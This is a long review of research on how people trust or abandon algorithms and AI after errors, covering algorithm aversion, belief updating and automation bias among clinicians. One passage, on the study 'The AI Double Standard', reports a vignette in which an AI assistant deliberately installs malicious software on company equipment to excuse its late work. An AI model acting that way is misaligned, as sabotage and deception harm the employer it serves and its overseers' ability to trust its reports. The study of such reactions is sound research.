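*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. Before starting, some students learned that a computer program would help them, and others that they would see a previous participant's answers. Students were told that the helper was not perfect, but they still expected the program to make only 14 errors in 200 photographs (93% accuracy). They expected the person to make 46 (77% accuracy). The user in the example above starts with almost the same expectations, 94% for the machine and 77% for the person.

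Psychologists sometimes call the expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly a "perfect automation" schema. Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar in their Study 3b, where the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6.

But expecting high accuracy is different from thinking a machine must be either sound or broken. A student who is certain that the program is right 93% of the time has no reason to react to one error, because they expected a few. A student who thinks it is almost certainly flawless but might be useless has good reason to react. Dzindolet and colleagues asked for a single number, which does not distinguish these students.

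Participants also expected too much of people. The control group in Study 3b thought they would get 17 states exactly right, but people actually got about 2. Relative to actual performance, they overrated themselves more than they overrated the model. Participants in Study 3a who had watched the model didn't report much disappointment either. Their average ratings of its performance were 2.99 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 (much worse than expected) to 5 (much better than expected).

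*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* challenges the disappointment account. In its experiments, participants learned how large an error the AI or the human forecaster had made before. They abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human. They did not abandon it when both had made the same error, or just because it had done worse than they expected it to. The paper concludes that people update "quite rationally" on which forecaster is better.

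This comparison can explain part of the 2015 result. Participants in Study 1 who had watched only the model thought it succeeded 28% of the time and expected to succeed 33% of the time themselves. They overrated themselves, but betting on themselves made sense given that belief. The comparison cannot explain the choices of people who had watched both forecasters and still rated the model higher.

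The soldier experiments suggest another reason for such choices. In one version, students answered each photograph themselves before seeing the program's answer, then decided whether cafeteria coupons would depend on the program's answers or their own. Even among students who learned that the program had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. Some wrote that a reward should depend on their own work. In one of the experiments, 44% of those paired with a human helper gave this kind of reason, compared with 17% of those paired with the program. These students may have thought the helper was accurate but still felt they should not be rewarded for work they had not done.

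People do not always abandon a machine after seeing it fail. Dzindolet and colleagues describe two earlier studies by Lee and Moray, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each part by hand or leave it to the automatic controls, and one part failed from time to time. People rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. Some stayed with manual control and others with automatic. Failure may have mattered less there because a plant operator who does nothing keeps the current arrangement, whereas someone betting on a forecaster has to make a new decision.

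### Do people think machines cannot learn?

An error matters less if whoever made it will learn from it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings for learning from mistakes favored the human, at between 3.67 and 3.91, and ratings for improving with practice were similar. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

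They overestimated the human forecasters. In Study 2, people's forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles during the 15 practice rounds and 28.6 afterwards, so feedback hardly helped.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested in seven preregistered studies whether the belief that machines cannot learn deters people from using them. According to The Living Library, when people clearly saw that an algorithm could learn from past mistakes, they trusted it more and became more inclined to prefer its predictions to a human's. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five further studies with money at stake, in which 1,167 participants making financial or healthcare decisions used an algorithm more when it was labeled "learning".

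Both results fit the idea that people see a machine's mistakes as permanent, but neither proves it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* defines learning as becoming more precise over time, so the label also implies greater accuracy, and people might respond to that even if they had never thought of machines as unable to learn. The ratings from the 2015 studies are also weak support, because Dietvorst and colleagues collected them as an exploratory measure.

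By contrast, *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that when an algorithm's error harmed a brand, consumers were less forgiving if the algorithm used machine learning, seemed human, or did subjective or interactive work. Today's chatbots usually fit all of these descriptions. The two lines of research may be measuring different things, since a person can expect a learning system to improve and still blame the company for its error.

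In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### What people do before they see an error

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no record of the algorithm's performance. The table shows the average weight of advice in four of their tests, in which the same advice was labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a person.

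| What people estimated | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' places in the Billboard chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again | 154 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so both labels were truthful. In the first three tasks, participants who saw the human label were also told that the advice came from a group, so the preference for the algorithm in those tasks can't have come from comparing it with a single fallible person. In the last test, the human label described one other participant, and it is reasonable to give that person's advice less weight. Another group in that test could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm.

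Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. The researchers believed that people generally dislike algorithms, and on average they expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Participants had given it 0.11 less.

In another experiment, 403 people did the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3a, choosing a forecaster without any practice. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own forecast. Their confidence in the model was about the same in both cases, so the difference came from how they saw the human forecaster.

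The final experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who forecast more often in their work. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from other people. The professionals relied little on either. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's when the advice was labeled as human, but less accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, because the public made more use of it.

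The professionals discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm, so a high opinion of their own judgment explains their behaviour better than algorithm aversion does. The loss of accuracy is less certain because it rests on only three events. For one of them, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, the advised probability was only 12%, but the sanctions happened. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, as 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

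The results of the 2015 and 2019 papers are compatible. Participants in the 2019 experiments never saw the algorithm err, and neither did the 2015 control group. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. In both papers, many people started out willing to rely on an algorithm, and in the 2015 studies, watching it perform made them less willing.

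Even people who prefer an algorithm can rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which showed algorithm appreciation but was only about a third of the most accurate weight for the algorithm.

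Better machines may widen that gap. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. In its experiment, 127 people made judgments with and without such an aid.

### When the machine is the usual choice

In most studies of algorithm aversion, the human is the established forecaster and the machine is the newcomer. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked whether people judge the machine more harshly because it is a machine or because it is new. Their two studies had 1,199 participants in total, all recruited online in the United States.

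In the first study, participants read about a college that screened applicants. Some read that human officers were the usual method, that they had been used for ten years and by 85% of the field, and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about an algorithm. The college then tested either the officers or the algorithm on old applications, and whichever it tested missed 16 of the 30 students who never graduated. Participants rated how serious and concerning the error was, from 1 to 6, and chose whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future. The second study used a similar story about a factory, where a human or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

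| Who erred | Usual method | Severity, college | Still recommended, college | Severity, factory | Still recommended, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.23 | 55% | 4.68 | 48% |
| Algorithm | Human | 5.01 | 11% | 5.36 | 6% |
| Human | Algorithm | 4.60 | 18% | 4.93 | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 19% | 5.16 | 31% |

When humans were the usual method at the college, participants judged the algorithm's error much more harshly than the identical human error (5.01 against 4.23). When algorithms were the usual method, the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 (4.91 against 4.60), mostly because participants judged the human more harshly and only slightly because they judged the algorithm more leniently.

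The recommendations changed more. When the algorithm was the usual method, the preference for humans disappeared at the college and reversed at the factory. Tariq and colleagues conclude that people are averse to whichever option is not the usual one, which explains part of what looks like algorithm aversion.

The table also shows how participants judged humans and algorithms when each was the usual method. After an error, 55% still recommended the human officers, but only 19% still recommended the algorithm. At the factory, the figures were 48% and 31%. A preference for the status quo therefore does not fully explain why participants were harsher towards the algorithm.

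Favouring the usual method may also not be a bias. A method that most colleges have used for ten years probably works tolerably well, and participants had no information about how the untested alternative would perform. Describing the algorithm as the usual method may have led them to expect it to be more accurate, a possibility Tariq and colleagues acknowledge. They did not preregister the studies, and participants were reacting to invented cases in which they had nothing to lose. If the result holds outside such cases, people should become more willing to keep using AI after an error as AI becomes the normal way to do a job.

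### Which jobs people would give to an AI

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total, to try to reconcile the conflicting findings. The studies covered 93 "decision contexts", such as diagnosing cancer (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). The researchers propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they believe both that the AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require considering what is unique about a person.

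Fraud detection meets both conditions, according to MIT. In therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, people want someone who will recognise their particular circumstances, so they may resist even an AI they believe is highly capable.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* measures preferences in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the usual spread of answers. People preferred AI by 0.27, a fairly small effect, when AI seemed capable and the task was impersonal. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. The paper's supplement splits the contexts into four groups and removes eight outliers. It shows that failing either condition was enough to turn the average preference against AI. People preferred humans by 0.43 when AI seemed capable but the task was personal, and by 0.47 when the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable.

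Results vary a lot around these averages. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed capable, 80% of new studies would find a preference between −0.14 and 0.67, according to the supplement's predictions, where a negative number favours humans. A new study of such a task could therefore still find mild aversion to AI.

Another limitation is that the participants in the original studies did not rate how capable AI seemed or how personal each task was. MIT Sloan reports that a group of coders gave these ratings. The analysis therefore cannot show that the people who thought AI was capable were the ones who preferred it. The finding about capability is also unsurprising, since one would expect people to favour AI for jobs it is generally thought to do well. The finding about personal tasks is more informative, because it shows that a reputation for accuracy is not always enough to make people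 prefer AI.

The articles in the analysis were published in 2022 or earlier, so they reflect opinions of scoring formulas, robots and earlier chatbots. A current chatbot can ask about a user's symptoms or family and adapt its answer, which may make it seem less impersonal than those systems. It may also seem more capable. Either difference could move a task from one group to another, even if the two conditions still hold.

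Qin and colleagues also tested whether preferences varied with other factors, such as whether the AI was a physical robot, how researchers measured the preference and the country's unemployment rate. The supplement's list of factors does not include whether participants had seen the AI make a mistake. The analysis can therefore help predict which tasks people will first give to an AI, but it does not test how they respond after it makes a mistake.

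## What do people conclude from one error about the AI's next answer?

A user who catches an AI in an error has to guess what else it will get wrong. This is fairly easy with people, since a pupil who cannot add fractions will probably struggle with algebra too, but AI often breaks this pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, point out that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven ability the "jagged frontier". Image-recognition models have it too. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found that models that are more accurate overall than people still differ from human perception in consistent ways.

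A user's prior about an AI includes beliefs about which abilities go together, and these beliefs determine how far the user generalises from an error. In the experiments so far, the number of errors has had a more consistent effect than how foolish each one looks. People tend to keep believing that an AI has one general level of ability, even when its record contradicts this.

### Errors a person would not make

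Suppose a user thinks someone is good at mathematics with probability 0.8. A good mathematician fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. A bad one fails them 30% and 90% of the time. If the person fails the easy problem, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{fails easy}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21$$

If they fail the hard problem instead, the probability falls only to 0.73. Suppose an AI's failures don't depend on what people find hard, so that a good AI fails 18% of problems of either kind and a bad one fails 50%. Either failure should then lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.59. A user who judges the AI as they would a person will lower it too much after the easy failure and too little after the hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit "human projection".

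They tested it with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, a model far behind today's, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to solve 80% of the problems on average, close to its actual score, but they expected about 90% success on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

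Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their prediction for another. According to the paper's regression estimates, their predictions were only about 5 percentage points lower after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, with predictions about 13 points higher after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

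Strange errors also put people off in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, the last two of which were failures. One group saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, and the other saw odder ones. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable failure explained where in the car to install one, and the odder failure discussed brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless.

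Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the odd failures. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who saw the odd failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups used Dewey, but these figures represent only about 6 and 15 people. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the odd failures were weak evidence of Dewey's quality, since most of its answers were very useful. However, because they studied only one chatbot, they could not test whether chatbots that make odder errors are generally worse.

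### What people will pay after an error

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves, and earned $0.50 each time it succeeded.

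The bidding method makes an honest bid the most profitable one. The computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least that high, the participant uses the tool and pays the drawn price rather than the bid. Otherwise, they cannot use the tool. For someone who thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success, using it is worth $0.25. If they bid $0.30, they may have to pay $0.28, and if they bid $0.20, they may miss a price of $0.22.

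The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average was $0.23 when the errors fell on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they fell on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .161).

The bids also fell less than the tool's record would justify. A participant who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids may have fallen less partly because participants doubted their own prompts, which would lower all the bids and narrow the gaps between them.

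The experiment does not rule out a penalty for errors on easy tasks. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the difference could be as large as three or four cents, which is at least as much as the drop in bids from two extra errors. A change in behaviour also might not show up in the averages, because participants who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones.

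Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found that people's estimates of accuracy clearly depended on how difficult the mislabelled sentences were. Participants read 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether they agreed with the label. In three versions, 22 of the 30 labels (73%) were right. Participants later put the accuracy at 66% when the errors fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones, and 78% when they fell on sentences that could have described either product.

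Nobody told participants in the labelling experiment which labels were wrong. In the version with easy errors, they caught nearly all of the errors. They rejected 36% of the labels and later estimated that 34% had been wrong, so there is no sign that they counted an easy error more heavily than any other error they noticed. They missed most of the errors on ambiguous sentences, often because they gave the label the benefit of the doubt. Anthis and colleagues showed every failure openly, which removed this difference in how many errors people noticed. The instructions in the labelling experiment never mentioned a machine, so its results may not depend on beliefs about AI at all.

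*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) supports the view that the error itself matters more than how easy it was to avoid. Participants rated an AI that was supposed to highlight people near railway tracks. Its ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about another 12 when the person was easy to see.

This does not explain why Anthis and colleagues' result conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's, since participants in both studies knew which answers had failed. One possible explanation is that easy errors affect people's estimates but not their spending. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be, and this rating fell further after easy errors. The evidence is thin because the result was significant in a one-sided test (p = .036) but would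 not have been in the more usual two-sided test.

In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict the returns of funds run by people and by algorithms, then decide whether to invest. The paired funds had nearly identical returns. Participants differed in how well they expected the algorithm to do and in how well it had to do before they would invest, and these two differences were uncorrelated. An error could therefore lower someone's estimate of an AI but leave it high enough that they keep using the AI. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the parents' choice of link did vary with the type of error.

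Familiarity with AI may also matter. Anthis and colleagues found that among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. More frequent readers and viewers showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. The analysis was exploratory and included many comparisons, so the finding needs a direct test.

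Another possible explanation is that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see what it is. For example, people accept that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. A user can work with a rule like "It fails on simple diagrams", but an answer about baby food to a question about car seats doesn't help them predict the next failure. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

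### From one task to the next

Chatbot users also have to decide whether an error in one task is a reason to expect errors in another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

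Participants whose belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. If, after grammar checking, one user thinks the AI is right 40% of the time and another thinks 80%, they will start travel planning 12 to 17 points apart. When the researchers left the earlier belief out of the model, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. That accuracy depended on the random order, so the pattern is not just due to some people giving high ratings to everything.

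Biswas and colleagues treat it as irrational to carry any belief about the assistant over from one task to another. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and participants could not have known beforehand how closely its abilities were related. But carrying beliefs over did mislead them here, because the assistant's accuracy varied so much between tasks.

Within each task, participants changed their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. The researchers asked them beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one, and used the replies to calculate how much evidence each person's starting belief was worth. The Bayesian change after each answer is then

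$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{current belief}}{n + t}$$

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the weight of the starting belief, measured in answers, and t is the number of answers seen. Someone who starts at 0.70 with a weight of 9 should drop by 0.70/10, or 7 percentage points, after one error. On average, participants moved about half as far as the formula requires, which here would be 3 or 4 points.

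They therefore reacted less than their earlier replies implied. Random noise in those replies would also make people look slower to update than they are, so "half" may exaggerate how much they underreacted. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people dismiss an AI after one error, though an average can hide a minority who do.

Participants' beliefs about the AI and about their own ability also predicted whether they let it answer. The odds were about 21% higher when their belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher. The researchers did not manipulate either belief, so these are associations, but they suggest that an AI error affects use less when users are less confident in their own ability.

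People can sometimes limit their distrust to the kind of question the AI got wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), five answers given with misplaced confidence were enough to have a lasting effect on users' trust. When the researchers placed such errors only in mathematics or only in trivia questions, users came to trust the AI less on the affected type than on the other, so distrust carried over only partly in both experiments.

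### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people draw different conclusions from an AI's record than from a person's. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Some participants read that the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, some that they came from a human doing the same, and some that they came from dice rolls. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

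When most of the outcomes were failures, slightly more than 20% of people counted on the AI or the human to succeed next. When most were successes, about 80% did. The figures for dice were about 40% and 65%. The shift was a little smaller for the AI than for the human, a difference that was significant in the main regression but not in a simpler test (p = .186).

Participants therefore did not treat the AI's failures as more revealing than a human's. This may be because nobody expects near-perfect predictions of share prices, so a failure is not surprising.

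Whether the failures came early or late made little difference for the AI or the human. With dice, participants expected the luck to turn.

A later choice was less favourable to the AI. After learning how well they had guessed, participants chose an AI or a human as the source of one last sequence. In both the group that had watched dice and the group that had watched humans, 82% chose the AI, compared with 57% of the group that had watched the AI. The sequences contained as many failures as successes, so a mediocre record seems to have made the AI less appealing but not the humans, whom few participants chose even after watching dice. If participants had only wanted a change, those who had watched humans should have chosen the AI more often than those who had watched dice, but they did not. The result resembles the 2015 finding that people turn away from a model after seeing it err.

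### From one AI to all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour damages the reputation of others. Participants read about an assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately put malicious software on company equipment to excuse its late work. When the assistant had no name, participants thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, whether human or AI. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated humans or AIs in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered their moral opinion of AIs, but the human's did not lower their moral opinion of humans.

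Sabotage is a moral offence, so this is weak evidence of how people generalise from honest errors. Manoli and colleagues describe more relevant evidence from Longoni and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. Biswas and colleagues cite a similar "one bad apple" effect, found by Richardson and colleagues, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

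Generalizing from one AI's error to other AIs is partly reasonable. Most people know hundreds of other people and only a few AI systems, so one more example should change their view of AI more than their view of people. Different chatbots can also share a fault, as ChatGPT and Claude did with the seahorse emoji. But a user who had given up on all chatbots after those errors would have missed the right answer from Google's AI Mode.

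A failure can also lead people to distrust the human who used the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 of the participants judged a technician supported by AI. Failure lowered their trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI. A small effect could have gone undetected in a sample of that size.

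### Beliefs that survive the evidence

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people give up the idea of one general ability after seeing plenty of evidence against it. Participants assigned 60 grade-school and high-school math problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of the problems at both levels, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best policy was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

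At the end, participants chose who would do a final batch of each kind of problem. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike presentation, 34% chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With Morgan, 55% found the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. Only 117 people took part. In a larger, earlier sample, fewer people also chose the AI for everything in the black-box version, but no more of them found the best policy, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard.

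Here, believing in the AI's general ability led some participants to rely on it too much. They had seen it beat people at hard problems and assumed it must also beat people at easy ones, even though they had seen it fail a third of the easy problems they gave it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

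A general disposition to trust machines also persists after people see errors. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of this disposition was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. This was true for the first task and for the second and third, when everyone had already seen the AI make mistakes.

Trust can also recover if people keep using the AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when users trusted an AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next question. But trust still rose over the whole session as users saw that the AI was usually accurate.

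## Why do people accept AI errors they could have caught?

In most experiments on how people react to AI errors, the researchers pointed the errors out. Outside these experiments, users usually have to notice errors themselves, and they have little reason to look for them when the AI is usually right. They sometimes accept an error even when they have evidence against it or have already reached the right answer. Much of the research on this comes from medicine, where researchers can compare clinicians' conclusions before and after they see an AI's advice.

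### How an error gets through

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient with a cough and a fever, and it suggests pneumonia. The doctor expects pneumonia, listens to the patient's chest, finds signs that fit, and stops before asking about recent travel. The chatbot didn't mention tuberculosis, so the doctor assumes there is no evidence for it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose a patient has tuberculosis, but a chatbot suggests a different disease and doesn't mention tuberculosis. A doctor who treats the wrong disease because the chatbot suggested it makes an error of commission, and also makes an error of omission by missing the tuberculosis because the chatbot did not raise it.

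The doctor can make both errors without thinking chatbots are infallible. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to where people direct their attention. A doctor with a full waiting room may be focused on something other than the chatbot's answer.

It can even be sound reasoning to treat a machine's silence as reassurance. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a scan shows a tumour, and uses software that flags 90% of tumours and 5% of healthy scans. If it flags nothing, the probability of a tumour falls to about 1%:

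$$P(\text{tumour} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.01$$

If the software catches only half of tumours of this kind, the probability falls to about 6%. If it doesn't look for them at all, the probability stays at 10%. A doctor who is wrong about what the software checks can therefore get the wrong probability even with correct arithmetic.

An expectation can also change what evidence a person sees. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat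 them.

Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct rating was 50 for both. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared the two groups' recoveries would therefore think the AI had been right. To find the mistake, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group.

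In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2. They could learn that it was useless only by leaving some patients untreated, but they treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" ones.

In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how they used the drug. However, every physician saw labels that supposedly came from an AI, so the same labels might have misled them just as much if they had come from a colleague. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. Their final ratings are harder to defend because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

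### From the cockpit to the clinic

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews became complacent. Skitka and colleagues concluded that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think carefully about what they already have.

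Similar errors then turned up in hospitals. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that wrong prompts from cancer-detection software made people reading scans miss cancers they had found without the software.

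Rosbach and colleagues report the overall figures from two earlier reviews. In one, wrong advice led clinicians to abandon correct judgements at rates of 6% to 11%. In the other, wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

Their own experiment gave a similar figure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In about 7% of cases, experts replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment could not rule out because no group repeated the task without the AI. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI.

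### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure the effect of AI errors more directly by planting them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

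Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Each gap partly reflects how much the right suggestions helped, as well as how much the wrong ones hurt. The radiologists also had some reason to trust the AI after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, since a system that erred 30% of the time would produce such a run only about 3% of the time.

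A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians whose 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, should have put them on guard. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

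The researchers inserted errors into three of the six AI recommendations given to half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The physicians' training did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

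Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used a much less accurate adviser. In their study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 LLM recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and learned after each decision whether the recommendation had been right.

In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations and about 84% of its right ones. This selectiveness gave them a good outcome in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything. Before learning the answer, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that people may accept advice even when they trust it less. Feedback had little effect on trust, which fell by only about half a point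 over the whole session even though the AI was wrong more often than right.

The problem extends beyond medicine to hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations favoured applicants of one race, participants did too, even when the bias was moderate.

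Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general difficulty in ignoring advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all of the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

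### What the user already thought

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI that assessed patients and helped decide what care they needed. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

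That scepticism helps only when the clinician's first opinion is right, and a wrong recommendation that agrees with them may go unexamined.

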